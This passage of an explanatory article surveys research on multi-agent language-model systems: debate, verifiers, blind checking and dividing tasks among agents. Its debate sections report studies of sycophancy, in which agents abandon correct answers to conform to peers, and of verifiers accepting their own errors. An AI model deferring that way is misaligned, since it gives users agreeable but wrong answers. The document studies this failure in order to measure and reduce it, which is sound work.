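To test the theorem, Choi and colleagues tracked the agents' average accuracy from the first round to the fifth. It stayed flat on most tests, but Qwen's accuracy on formal logic fell from 49.4% to 40.5%. By the first round, however, the agents had already read one another's answers once. Qwen agents working alone got 81.4% of the arithmetic problems right, but after one exchange they averaged 54.0%. Llama's accuracy fell from 73.2% to 63.4%. The theorem doesn't predict drops this large, which suggest that the first exchange harmed accuracy on arithmetic.

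### When agents give way

To study how agents change their answers, Wynn and colleagues formed ten groups of three agents from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and had each group debate for two rounds. On CommonsenseQA, all ten groups were less accurate after debating than in a vote on their first answers, by 0.8 to 8.0 percentage points. On MMLU, seven groups did worse. The biggest drop was from 40.0% to 28.0%, for a group of one Llama and two Mistral agents, but the group with one agent from each model rose from 57.8% to 63.4%. On GSM8K, six groups improved. Many of the smaller changes could be due to chance.

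When agents changed between right and wrong, they more often moved from right to wrong than the other way. This doesn't necessarily mean that wrong arguments were more persuasive, because agents that start with mostly right answers have more of them to lose. If a group is right on a share A of the questions, spoils a share s of its right answers and corrects a share c of its wrong ones, its accuracy changes by

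(1 − A)c − As

When agents start at 75% accuracy, debate raises accuracy only if it corrects wrong answers at more than three times the rate at which it spoils right ones. At 95%, the ratio must be more than 19 to 1. Debate therefore becomes harder to justify as models improve, unless they also get much better at defending correct answers.

Wynn and colleagues found that agents were most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent shared it. Switching in that situation can be reasonable, even if it can look like conformity, because agreement among peers can itself be evidence. If three agents are each right 60% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and their errors are independent, an agent that disagrees with the other two is right only 40% of the time and should switch. But a vote already uses this evidence without the extra computation a debate requires. Copies of one model also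 often share their mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than in this example.

When Wynn and colleagues promised the agents a payoff for each correct answer and told them to maximize it, the agents were no less likely to abandon right answers, and in many cases they did so more often.

Yao and colleagues call the problem sycophancy, an excessive tendency to agree. They studied debates in which the agents initially disagreed and at least one was right, and counted a debate as a failure unless every agent ended with the right answer. Without a judge, pairs of agents failed in 55–63% of these debates on MMLU-Pro and 80–86% on CommonsenseQA. Two agents that settled every disagreement by tossing a coin would fail only 50% of the time, although the reported rates also count debates that ended without agreement as failures. Groups of three failed less often, in 27–37% of debates on MMLU-Pro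 and 43–52% on CommonsenseQA.

GPT-5-mini also rated how sycophantic the agents' replies were. Agents rated more sycophantic abandoned right answers more often, with a correlation of 0.90. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the rating instructions defined sycophancy partly as changing an answer to match the others, so the two measures would overlap even if sycophancy caused none of the errors.

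Yao and colleagues ran a more direct test by changing the agents' instructions. They wrote eight personas, from a "troublemaker" who reasons independently to a "peacemaker" who seeks harmony even at the cost of accuracy, and tried every pairing. The worst pairs were usually peacemakers. Yao and colleagues recommend mixing the two types, but when Qwen debated Llama on CommonsenseQA, two troublemakers did best. That pair scored 82.1%, below the 85.5% Qwen scored alone. The best persona setting's score is also partly due to luck, since they picked it from up to 81 combinations on the same questions. Giving the judge a more or less agreeable persona made little difference.

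#### Disagreement that changes nothing

Agents can also argue without changing their answers. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had newer models, including GPT-5.6 and Qwen3.8-27B, debate 50 survey questions about political and social issues. Before each reply, an agent received friendly, neutral or hostile instructions. The friendly instructions were to look for common ground, and the hostile ones were to test every position and not agree without a good reason.

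The instructions greatly changed how much the agents said they agreed. Depending on the group, they reported strong agreement in 71–96% of replies under friendly instructions and in 10–19% under hostile ones. Yet Qian found that each agent's last choice matched its first in 92–97% of cases. In another experiment, one agent received secret instructions to oppose its partner's central conclusion. The partner changed its choice in 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% in an ordinary debate.

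This may be partly because an agent sees its own earlier answer. When Qwen3.8-27B read only the question, it gave the option it had chosen an average probability of 45.9%, compared with 93.0% when the text also included its stated answer. But in the 55 cases where an agent said it strongly agreed with a partner's criticism, it usually then chose a different option.

These questions have no correct answers, so the experiment doesn't measure accuracy. It also doesn't show whether newer models are better than the older ones at keeping right answers, because agents may change their opinions less readily than their factual answers. But it does show that a heated transcript is poor evidence that agents have reconsidered anything. Qian suspects that debate would change more if the agents started with different information.

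### Where debate has helped

The most favorable results come from logic puzzles. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) used puzzles in which knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie and spies may do either. The agents had to work out each character's role from what the characters said. In the standard setup, a strong, a middling and a weak model each first tried to solve the whole puzzle alone. They then discussed one character at a time and could revise their answers after each discussion.

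| Puzzles solved | 4 characters | 6 characters | 8 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average agent, before debate | 35.3% | 27.1% | 22.7% |
| Average agent, after debate | 77.1% | 55.6% | 44.9% |
| Group vote, before debate | 17.3% | 6.0% | 3.3% |
| Group vote, after debate | 69.3% | 46.7% | 36.0% |

Here the individual agents improved a great deal, which voting can't explain. The puzzles suit debate because an agent can check an argument for itself. If one agent claims that a character is a knight, another can show that the character's statement would then contradict the rest of the puzzle. Correct arguments should therefore persuade more than wrong ones, which the theorem doesn't account for. In a dispute about someone's birthday, by contrast, agents relying only on memory can't refute one another's dates.

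The results have limits. The vote before debate was unusually weak because two weaker agents could outvote the best one. A stronger model such as GPT-5 also broke ties in the final vote, although this can't explain why the individual agents improved. Wu and colleagues didn't test a single agent working through the characters alone with the same amount of computation. They conclude that the strongest participant effectively limits how well a debate can do, so a developer who knows which agent is strongest should test it alone.

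Even on these puzzles, agents usually stayed with a mistaken majority. Gemini 2.5 Flash corrected itself in 34.4% of such cases, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so in as few as 3.6%. When the majority was right, its members kept the right answer more than 97% of the time. Groups did better when their first answers had no clear majority, presumably because the agents had no majority to conform to. A second full round of debate had no significant effect, nor did showing the agents one another's confidence. Larger teams did better, but Wu and colleagues enlarged the team by adding the strongest model, so the benefit may not have come from size.

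#### Protecting right answers

If agents lose right answers during a debate, one remedy is to make those answers harder to change. Choi and colleagues first tested an ideal version, in which an agent that gives the right answer keeps it for the rest of the debate. After five rounds, Qwen's average accuracy was 82.9%, compared with 76.9% for a vote without debate. This rule requires an answer key, so nobody can use it in practice. It also exaggerates what good arguments could achieve, because even agents that guess at random get a new chance each round and keep every right answer.

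They then tried two rules that don't require knowing the correct answers. Under the first, an agent keeps its answer if it matches the previous round's majority. Under the second, it adopts the majority's answer with a probability of 30% and otherwise answers again. Both rules raised the accuracy of a two-round debate from about 73% to 76%, still slightly below a vote without debate. They work by making the debate behave more like a vote, so they preserve the majority's answer whether or not it is correct.

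A more promising approach is to give the agents something they can check, as in the logic puzzles. In the lease example, the program could require any agent that changes its answer to quote the clause that persuaded it. The third agent could then defend its answer by pointing to the clause, and disagreement from the other two alone would not count as a reason to switch.

### Signs of a failing debate

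A developer can spot most of these problems by saving every agent's answer after every round, starting with the independent ones. On a set of questions with known answers, the following are warning signs:

- The final vote is no more accurate than a vote on the first answers. The saved answers already contain both, so this comparison costs nothing extra. If the two are level, the developer is paying for discussion that doesn't help.
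- The group spoils more right answers than it corrects wrong ones. Suppose the first vote is right on 150 of 200 questions. If the debate then corrects 8 of the 50 wrong answers and spoils 14 of the 150 right ones, it has a better rate of correction (16%) than of spoiling (9%), but it still ends up six answers worse off.
- Accuracy peaks early and then falls. The developer should stop the debate at the peak, using different questions to choose the number of rounds and to measure the final result.
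- Agents that start out alone with the right answer almost never persuade the others. Winning over a mistaken majority is the main thing a debate can do that a vote can't.
- The answer changes when the program shuffles the order of the messages.
- Many of the replies marked wrong contain the right answer in an unexpected format.

A developer who has no known answers to check against can still read the replies in which agents changed their minds. If those replies mostly restate a peer's conclusion without pointing to a specific error or new evidence, the agents are probably deferring to one another. If the agents never change their minds, despite sharp criticism, the debate is adding text without changing the answers.

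Growing agreement isn't a sign of success, so a system that abstains when its agents disagree should still go by their first, independent answers.

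## Having one agent check another against evidence

When a debater has to quote the lease clause behind its answer, the other agents can look up that clause. A developer can also add a verifier that reads the lease independently and has no answer of its own to defend.

### Checking one claim at a time

A typical check works as follows:

1. Split the text into single claims that make sense on their own. "It is ninety days" becomes "The lease sets a notice period of ninety days."
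2. Fetch evidence for each claim from the user's documents, a search engine or a database, or by running a program.
3. Have the verifier work out what the evidence shows without seeing the writer's conclusion. For instance, ask "What notice period does the lease set?" and compare the reply with the claim.
4. Correct the claim if the evidence gives a different answer, and remove it if the evidence doesn't settle the matter. If what remains no longer answers the user's question, abstain.

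In step 3, asking "Is the notice period ninety days?" reveals the writer's answer and encourages the verifier to agree. "How many days' notice must the tenant give?" hides the number but still implies that the lease sets one, so the verifier must also be allowed to reply that the lease doesn't specify a number.

### What a verifier can add

Checking has the clearest benefit when the verifier has evidence that the writer didn't have. For example, a verifier that reads a full lease can correct a writer that worked from a summary.

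A verifier may also help simply because it did not write the text it checks. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) compared how models treat an error in their own output with how they treat the same error in text from someone else. On average, models failed to correct 64.5% of the errors in their own output that they could correct in outside text. For Claude Sonnet 4, the figure was 41.4%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error may be a simpler remedy than a second agent. It reduced this blind spot by 89.3%, according to *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026).

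Finally, checking an answer can be easier than producing one. Finding the prime factors of a large number is hard, but anyone can check a proposed pair by multiplying them. To check which lung a shadow is in, however, a verifier has to find the shadow on the X-ray again, which is most of the original work. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu et al., 2025) found that verifiers often solve the whole problem themselves and compare answers. In 39.1% of the cases where verifiers rejected a correct answer to a hard problem, they had made a mistake in their own solution.

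### How many false claims remain

Suppose a report contains 100 claims, 20 of them false. A verifier catches 70% of the false claims and wrongly rejects 10% of the true ones. It removes 14 false claims and 8 true ones, leaving 78 claims, of which 6 (7.7%) are false. If the verifier shares many of the writer's errors and catches only 30% of the false claims, 14 of the remaining 86 claims (16.3%) are false, and the report has still lost 8 true ones.

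In general, if a share f of the claims is false, and the verifier rejects a share c of the false claims and a share w of the true ones, the share that remains false is

f(1 − c) / [f(1 − c) + (1 − f)(1 − w)]

When c equals w, the verifier rejects true and false claims at the same rate, and this reduces to f. Such a verifier shortens the report without making it more reliable.

As writers improve, a larger share of the verifier's rejections are wrong. If only 2 of the 100 claims are false, the same verifier removes on average 1.4 false claims and 9.8 true ones, or seven true claims for every false one. The developer might then do better to have the verifier flag claims for a person to check instead of removing them.

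*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) uses a measure called verifier gain, the accuracy of the accepted answers minus the writer's original accuracy. In the example, the gain is 12.3 points with the better verifier and 3.7 with the worse one. The measure also predicts the results of letting the writer try again after each rejection, so a developer can estimate the benefit of many retries from a single round of checking.

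### Why a model misses its own mistakes

Lu and colleagues tested 37 open models on nine sets of problems, from Sudoku to graduate-level science. Models gained least from checking their own answers, somewhat more from checking answers by other models in the same family, and most from checking answers by models in other families. Stronger models were also more likely to accept a wrong answer if it came from themselves or a model in the same family. The gains may be small partly because recent models already check their work as they write. Qwen3 models used phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of their answers, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

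Part of the advantage of checking other families' answers may come from which models wrote them. The other families in the test included many weaker models, whose mistakes are easier to spot than a strong model's own.

Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, controlled for this. They collected wrong answers to questions about medical images from six small open models and had every model judge all of them, without revealing which model had written which. Their analysis adjusted for how lenient each verifier was and how easy each writer's errors were to accept. Even so, each model's odds of accepting an error were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the error was its own. A verifier that accepts 60% of comparable errors by others would therefore accept 78% to 93% of its own.

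Approving a wrong answer does more damage when the system uses the verdict as feedback. Jin and colleagues had each model answer, check and revise over five turns. Depending on the question set, 67–96% of initially wrong answers ended up wrong but approved, and only 1.5–5.9% were corrected.

#### Do models prefer their own writing?

A judge might also simply like its own model's style. This is hard to measure, because a strong model may rank its own answers first for the good reason that they are the best. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) deals with the problem by comparing different judges' rankings of the same answer:

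bias = average rank from the other models' judges − rank from the writer's own model

Rank 1 is the best. If the outside judges rank an answer third on average and the model that wrote it ranks it first, the bias is 2.

Studies that try to separate self-preference from answer quality disagree on how much models favor their own text. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) used pairs of answers of equal quality and found that eight of 20 judges favored their own text, nine disfavored it and three were nearly neutral. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) attributes much of the apparent preference to judges' uncertainty on hard questions. Correcting for that uncertainty removed almost 99% of the apparent preference on competition mathematics, but seven of 11 models still showed a significant preference on MMLU. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*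 (2026) found that models favor model-written text in general, with no detectable extra preference for their own. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) found little or no preference when models revise a draft to meet instructions that a program can check.

Developers should hide the writer's identity from the verifier, since this is easy and *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that labels naming the writer bias the verdict. But hiding it won't fix the problem Jin and colleagues measured, because their verifiers accepted their own errors even without labels.

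### Hiding the answer from the verifier

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MARCH*, use blind checking to train a model. One model plays three roles, each with different information:

| Role | Reads | Writes |
|---|---|---|
| Solver | The user's question and the retrieved documents | An answer |
| Proposer | The Solver's answer | A question for each important number in it |
| Checker | The Proposer's questions and the documents | Its own answer to each question, with the evidence |

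The Checker never sees the Solver's text or numbers, and must reply "Cannot answer" if the documents don't contain the information. It answers each question several times, and a program compares its most common answer with the Solver's number. The reward is 0 if every number matches and −1 if any differs.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method, then adjusts the model in small steps to make high-scoring outputs more likely. It uses the same reward for the Solver's answers and the Checker's. This training requires questions and documents but no answer key.

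The researchers, most of them at Alibaba, trained Llama 3.1 8B on either 4,721 biomedical questions or 9,000 general ones. Its scores rose on every group of tests:

| | Before training | Biomedical training | General training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers consistent with the documents (RAGTruth and FaithBench) | 55.2% | 74.9% | 75.2% |
| Answers fully supported by a long document (FACTS Grounding) | 57.1% | 85.2% | 80.1% |
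| Choosing the better of two answers (ContextualJudgeBench) | 29.7% | 52.3% | 51.6% |
| Questions that connect several facts (three tests) | 19.3% | 35.7% | 37.8% |

These are large gains in the trained model's own output. The three roles operate during training, so the scores don't measure how many errors a Checker would catch in a finished product. Li and colleagues also reported the version of the model that scored highest on the evaluation tests themselves, which inflates the reported scores. They compared different rewards and base models but didn't test a Checker that could see the answer, so we don't know how much hiding the answer helped.

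The all-or-nothing reward worked better than a penalty proportional to the share of wrong numbers, averaging 61.3% against 55.5% over seven tests. But it also encourages the model to make fewer claims. If each number has a 98% chance of matching, an answer with 20 numbers avoids the penalty 67% of the time, and one with three numbers 94% of the time. The Proposer did ask fewer questions as training went on, though telling it to ask at least three largely stopped the decline.

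As built, MARCH checks only numbers. In one published example, the Solver summarizes a form of parkinsonism found in Guadeloupe and reports hallucinations in "52–59%" of patients. The Proposer asks for the lower and upper figures, and the Checker finds both. But according to the Checker's notes, 52% refers to one group of patients and 59% to another. Both numbers pass, although the Solver has turned two separate findings into a range.

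#### When a blind verifier repeats the mistake

Hiding the answer from the verifier prevents it from simply agreeing, but it may still make the same error independently. When Jin and colleagues had models answer again without seeing their earlier wrong answers, 79% of the new answers repeated the error or were compatible with it.

A narrower question worked better. MirageCheck has the model answer again without seeing its first answer, then writes a neutral question that would distinguish the two answers. For the lease, this question might be "Which clauses let the tenant leave before month twelve?" A fresh copy of the model answers it without seeing either earlier answer, and MirageCheck accepts the original answer only if the fresh copy's answer supports it. MirageCheck accepted 14.6 percentage points fewer wrong answers than the best method that only hid the answer. In an early version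 of the test, it caught 23.9% of the wrong answers that the verifier had accepted, but also rejected 12.1% of the right ones.

### Separating retrieval from the number of agents

A verifier that can search for evidence may do well because of the evidence rather than because it is a second agent. *Tool-MAD* (Jeong, Choi and colleagues, 2026) provides figures that partly separate these two effects. In this system, two agents debate whether a claim is true. One retrieves passages from a stored copy of Wikipedia articles, and the other searches the live web. After each round, each agent reads the other's answer and may write a new search query.

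The system also scores each reply for relevance to the original claim and for faithfulness, which is the share of the reply's statements that the retrieved passages support. The debate ends early only if the agents agree and their scores are high enough. Otherwise, a judge decides after three rounds.

Jeong and colleagues tested different pairs of agents on 200 claims from each of four collections, all running on GPT-4o-mini. The averages are:

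| Pair of agents | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Neither has a tool | 51.8% |
| One searches the web, the other has no tool | 55.1% |
| One searches Wikipedia, the other has no tool | 61.1% |
| Both search the web | 62.9% |
| Both search Wikipedia | 63.3% |
| One searches Wikipedia, the other the web | 71.0% |

All of these systems have two debaters, so the differences between their scores can't come from adding an agent. Giving both agents the same tool adds about 11 points, and giving them different tools adds about eight more. GPT-4o-mini alone scored 47.0%, so a second agent without tools adds at most about five points.

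Jeong and colleagues did not test a single agent with both tools. Their single agent that searched Wikipedia scored only 44.0%, but it followed a different procedure, without the scores or the judge. The eight-point gain from using different tools may therefore reflect a wider choice of evidence, which a single agent could also use. The margin of error on each collection is about six or seven points either way, though the best pair led on all four.

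Better searching also helped in some cases. A first query about the "ownership history" of a newspaper in Trinidad and Tobago returned only part of that history. After reading the other agent's answer, the agents asked about the relationship between two named companies and found the chain of ownership. New evidence can also lower a measured score. For one claim about a police department in Florida, the web agent found that the department's chief had recently died. The answer key predated the death, so it still listed the claim as supported.

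### Judges, votes and a tribunal on the same evidence

*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba et al., 2026) compares ways of reading evidence by giving every system the same documents. It uses 300 claims from AVeriTeC, a collection of real claims that professional fact-checkers have investigated. For each claim, each system received the fact-checkers' evidence mixed with passages about other claims, usually eight passages in all, and could not search for more. The right verdict was "supported" for 105 claims, "refuted" for 105, "not enough information" for 45 and "conflicting evidence" for 45.

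The simplest system was a judge, a single model that reads the passages and gives a verdict. The vote asked the same judge five times, with the passages in a different order each time. The most elaborate system, which they call a Tribunal, worked as follows:

1. An Advocate proposes findings for or against the claim and quotes the passage behind each one. A Challenger independently proposes counter-evidence and missing qualifications.
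2. A program checks that each quotation really appears in the passage.
3. An Auditor reads each quotation without knowing who proposed it or what it is supposed to show, and decides whether it supports or refutes the claim.
4. The program admits a finding if the Auditor's reading matches the proposer's and no further rule blocks it.
5. The program issues a certificate, a verdict with its supporting quotations, if the admitted findings point one way. If it has admitted none, it abstains.

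In the table, "9B" and "27B" are Qwen 3.5 models with 9 and 27 billion parameters, and Gemma is a 31-billion-parameter model from Google. "No decision" includes a few runs that failed. The last column also gives credit for "no decision" on claims where the evidence really was insufficient.

| System | Right decisions | Wrong decisions | No decision | Correct verdicts of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
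| 9B judge | 153 | 50 | 97 | 186 |
| 27B judge | 118 | 28 | 154 | 156 |
| Gemma judge | 121 | 38 | 141 | 157 |
| Vote of five, 9B | 163 | 49 | 88 | 196 |
| Tribunal, all 9B | 130 | 36 | 134 | 164 |
| Tribunal, all 27B | 121 | 32 | 147 | 156 |
| Tribunal, 9B with 27B Auditor | 118 | 31 | 151 | 153 |
| Tribunal, 27B with 9B Auditor | 126 | 30 | 144 | 161 |
| Tribunal, 27B with Gemma Auditor | 130 | 38 | 132 | 164 |

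Alone, the Tribunal gave between 153 and 164 correct verdicts, fewer than the 9B judge. It did better as a second stage, replacing the judge's verdict only when the Tribunal issued a certificate. With 9B models throughout, this combination got 195 claims right. The Tribunal corrected 16 of the judge's mistakes and overturned seven of its correct verdicts. The vote did just as well, with 196, and used slightly fewer tokens per claim (about 19,000 against 21,000). Both gains over the judge are about three points, and the lower end of each margin of error is at or near zero.

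#### What abstention costs and saves

The Tribunal lost mainly because it abstained. The all-9B version's certificates were slightly more reliable than the judge's decisions (78% correct against 75%), but it made no decision on 134 claims. It also had almost no way to return "conflicting evidence", which in practice limited it to about 255 correct claims.

For hallucination, the number of wrong decisions matters more than the total. The vote gave ten more correct verdicts than the single 9B judge but made almost as many wrong decisions, 49 against 50. The all-9B Tribunal made 36. If each wrong decision cancels out one right one, the vote leads the Tribunal by 114 to 94. But if each wrong decision cancels out three right ones, the vote scores 16 and the all-9B Tribunal 22. With the same weighting, the Tribunal with 27B proposers and a 9B Auditor scores 36, while the 27B judge alone scores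 34 and uses less than a quarter of that Tribunal's tokens. A developer who wants fewer false statements may therefore need only a more cautious single model.

Some abstentions were avoidable. One claim was that tourism makes up 24% of Kenya's economy, but three passages put the share between 8.2% and 10.9%. All three judges (the larger Qwen, the smaller Qwen and Gemma) found that the passages refuted the claim. The Auditor in the all-27B Tribunal agreed, but the program rejected its finding because a rule required the claim to state a time period and it didn't.

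#### Why a larger or unrelated Auditor didn't help

A larger Auditor did not make certificates more reliable, although Pavlíček and colleagues had predicted before running the study that it would. With 9B proposers and a 27B Auditor, 79% of the certificates were correct, compared with 81% for 27B proposers and a 9B Auditor. The 27B Auditor was mainly stricter. From the same 9B proposers, it admitted 68 supporting findings, while the 9B Auditor admitted 106.

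One claim named two men sentenced to eight months in prison for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the attack and the sentences without naming the men. The 9B judge labelled the claim as supported, as the human fact-checkers had. The 27B judge answered "not enough information" because the evidence didn't include the names. This answer is defensible under its instructions, which Pavlíček and colleagues had developed using the 9B model. They also ran every model in compressed form with its reasoning switched off, so the 27B model might do better in another setup.

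They had expected an Auditor from another model family to make different mistakes, but the judges often made the same ones, which may explain why using one failed. On a scale similar to CAPA's, from 0 (no more overlap than accuracy explains) to 1, the 27B Qwen judge and the Gemma judge scored 0.78, while the two Qwen judges of different sizes scored 0.52. When the 27B and Gemma judges were both wrong, they gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of 124 claims.

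This doesn't contradict the average advantage that Lu and colleagues found for other families. Family is only a rough guide to whether two models err differently, and here it was misleading. The Tribunal helped the 27B judge most when the Auditor was the 9B model, whose errors overlapped least with that judge's. It added ten points, but that only brought the total to 186, which the 9B judge reached on its own.

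### Catching a stronger model's errors

Zhou and colleagues had 15 models, GPT-4o and 14 others with 2 to 72 billion parameters, write answers to questions in mathematics, general knowledge and logic. Each model also checked the answers written by all the others. To compare writers fairly, they measured how often checkers caught errors on problems that every writer had answered wrongly at least once.

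Errors by better writers were much harder to catch. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers by Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. Strong writers make a mistake early and then reason consistently from it, so their wrong answers read well, while weak writers tend to contradict themselves or make other visible slips. In the example of 100 claims, catching 68% of the false claims would leave 8.2% of the remaining claims false. Catching 17% would leave 18.7% false, only slightly below the original 20%.

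The difficulty of the problem also matters. On problems of medium difficulty, the better a verifier was at solving the problems, the better it was at checking answers to them. On hard mathematics, further improvements in the verifier brought little benefit, and the average of its success rates at recognising right answers and wrong ones levelled off at about 65%. When the writer was strong, GPT-4o was hardly more useful as a verifier than Qwen2.5-7B, because neither helped much.

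A verifier that only rereads a stronger model's answer is therefore unlikely to catch many of its errors. It should catch more when it can check the answer without being as capable as the stronger model, such as by running the code or comparing a number with the source document.

### Which role deserves the stronger model

If the system answers from memory or by reasoning, the stronger model should usually write the answer. A weaker writer with a strong verifier can come close to a better writer. When GPT-4o checked the answers to a set of fairly easy mathematics problems, the gap between Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 2 27B shrank from 10.3 points to 2.5. But a developer who can afford GPT-4o as a verifier can also have it write the answer, and should compare the two options at equal compute. Pairing a weak writer with a strong verifier makes most sense when the writer is very cheap and checking takes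 few tokens.

If the writers only submit quotations for a verifier to rule on, the verifier should be chosen more carefully than the writers. Two Tribunals with the same Auditor reached the same outcome on 85–95% of the claims, even with different proposers. The weakest judge in the study, which judged only 99 claims correctly on its own, did no visible harm as a Challenger. Pavlíček and colleagues recommend choosing the Auditor by how well it judges similar evidence, not by its size.

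### Testing a verifier with planted errors

A verifier that approves everything looks 80% accurate if 80% of the claims are true. A developer can find out how it really performs by giving it claims whose truth is already known:

1. Collect at least 100 true claims and 100 false ones, with the evidence for each. Make some of the false claims by altering true ones: change a number, drop a condition, swap two names or cite a clause that doesn't support the sentence.
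2. Include real mistakes by the model that will do the writing. Planted errors may be easier to spot than a strong writer's own, and a verifier from the same model may overlook mistakes that it would make itself.
3. Mix the claims, hide who wrote them and don't tell the verifier how many are false.
4. Record the share of false claims caught and the share of true claims rejected, separately for each kind of error. With 100 false claims, a catch rate of 70% has a margin of error of about nine points either way.
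5. Put both rates into the formula above, using the writer's actual error rate. The test set is half false, so the share of errors left in it says little about normal use.
6. Replace the relevant evidence with passages on similar topics. The verifier should now decline to decide.
7. Read a sample of the approved claims together with the evidence that the verifier cited.

Pavlíček and colleagues ran the test in step 6 on all 300 claims. The 9B judge still decided 43 and the 27B judge 21, while the all-9B Tribunal issued 38 certificates. Many of these verdicts were correct, perhaps because the models had learned the answer in training or a passage happened to be relevant. Others had no proper basis. For the claim that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals, the Tribunal found a passage about a different story that mentioned a prank website called React 365. Both proposers quoted it as a refutation,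 the program confirmed the quotation was genuine, and the 9B Auditor approved it.

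## Dividing facts and tasks among agents

When an orchestrator divides a job, each agent relies on other agents' statements. A verifier at the end may catch an early mistake too late, after it has shaped several parts of the result. This risk depends mainly on how the parts of the job relate to one another.

### When division should help

An orchestrator divides a job most safely when the parts don't depend on one another's results. If the tenant wants to compare three flats, a separate agent can research each, and a mistake about one flat won't affect the findings about the others.

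Division may also help when the material is too long for one agent to read at once, or long enough that the agent overlooks facts in the middle. Three agents that each read a third of a long file can avoid both problems if the evidence for each point lies within one third. But if page 4 defines "rent" to include service charges, an agent that starts on page 200 will misread the rent clause.

Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language model teams as distributed systems*, compare such teams to networks of computers that share a job. They report that the gains from adding agents follow the classical laws of that field, which depend on the structure of the task. The best known of these is Amdahl's law. If n workers can share a fraction s of the job, and the rest has to happen in order, then

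speedup = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/n)

With four agents, a job that is 80% shareable runs 2.5 times as fast as it would with one agent, but a job that is 20% shareable runs only 1.2 times as fast. Adding more agents can never make the second job run more than 1.25 times as fast. These figures leave out the time that agents spend on messages, so real teams do worse.

Errors also accumulate when each step depends on the last. Suppose five agents each write one part of a report, and each makes a mistake 5% of the time. If the parts are separate, 5% of them are wrong on average. If each part builds on the one before, and a wrong input always leads to a wrong output, the last part is wrong 23% of the time, and 14% of all parts are wrong on average. The same arithmetic applies to a single agent taking the five steps alone, but that agent can still see its earlier work, so at step four it may notice that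 step two can't be right. An agent that receives only the result of step two has much less information to check it against.

### How a false statement becomes a premise

Suppose the first agent reports that the tenant's lease requires ninety days' notice, though the lease sets no notice period. A second agent works out that if she gives notice on 1 April, she can't leave before 30 June. She wants to leave on 1 June, so a third agent adds a month's rent to her costs. A fourth drafts a letter to the landlord offering to pay the extra rent.

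The last three agents all did their jobs correctly. Yet one invented number has produced a false date, a false sum and a letter that offers money the tenant may not owe. A verifier that checks the arithmetic will find nothing wrong. Only an agent that goes back to the lease can find the error, and the later agents have little reason to, because the notice period reached them as an established fact. (Handovers can also lose the user's own constraints.)

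### Five designs on six kinds of work

To find out when division pays off, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in five arrangements:

- A single agent does all the work.
- Independent agents work without communicating. A program then joins their outputs, without comparing them or taking a vote.
- In a centralized system, an orchestrator directs three subagents and combines their results.
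- In a decentralized system, three agents debate until they reach a consensus.
- A hybrid system has an orchestrator but also lets the subagents exchange some messages directly.

Each combination of model, arrangement and benchmark counts as one configuration, and the latest version of the study has 260. Average success rates were as follows:

| Benchmark | Single agent | Best multi-agent design | Worst multi-agent design |
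|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | 63.1% (centralized) | about 55% (independent) |
| BrowseComp-Plus (finding facts on the web) | 31.8% | 34.7% (decentralized) | about 21% (independent) |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | 66.4% (decentralized) | about 56% (independent) |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | 35.0% (independent) | 27.8% (centralized) |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 52.2% | 51.1% (hybrid) | 44.4% (independent) |
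| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8% | 34.6% (hybrid) | 17.0% (independent) |

The relative changes ranged from +80.8% on financial analysis to −70.0% on planning. Averaged over all six benchmarks, decentralized systems succeeded 47.7% of the time, the single agent 46.6%, centralized systems 46.3%, hybrids 45.2% and independent agents 37.0%.

Records of the agents' work help explain the extremes. In one financial task, the subagents researched regulation and news, company filings, and the effects on operations, and the orchestrator combined their findings. The single agent had to do these searches one after another and made little progress on any of them. In PlanCraft, a single agent made a diorite wall by looking up the recipe, moving the diorite to the crafting grid, and crafting. The centralized system assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory, and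 a third to craft. The first two agents were unnecessary because the lookup is instant and every agent can see the inventory.

Kim and colleagues say they gave every system the same compute, an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt. Other figures in the paper suggest that the multi-agent systems used more. The centralized systems took an average of 27.7 turns, compared with 7.2 for the single agent. Their success rate was nearly the same as the single agent's, but they had less than a third as many successes per thousand tokens, which implies that they used about three times as many tokens. The multi-agent systems did worse on planning despite the extra compute, which strengthens the negative results. But a single agent with three times the tokens might have closed part of the gap in financial analysis, so the positive results are weaker evidence for multi-agent systems.

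Developers who use an orchestrator must also decide which role gets the better model. On BrowseComp-Plus, Kim and colleagues paired a strong and a weak model from the same company, trying each as the orchestrator. The systems scored slightly higher when the subagents used the strong model, by two points for OpenAI's models and five points each for Google's and Anthropic's. With 100 tasks, these differences could be due to chance, though all three favored strong subagents.

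#### What the error figures measure

*Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, Kim and Liu's (2026) summary for Google's research blog, gives the study's best-known numbers, which are that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times and centralized systems only 4.4 times. Independent agents failed on 63% of tasks and the single agent on 53%, so they gave about 1.2 times as many wrong answers, not 17 times as many.

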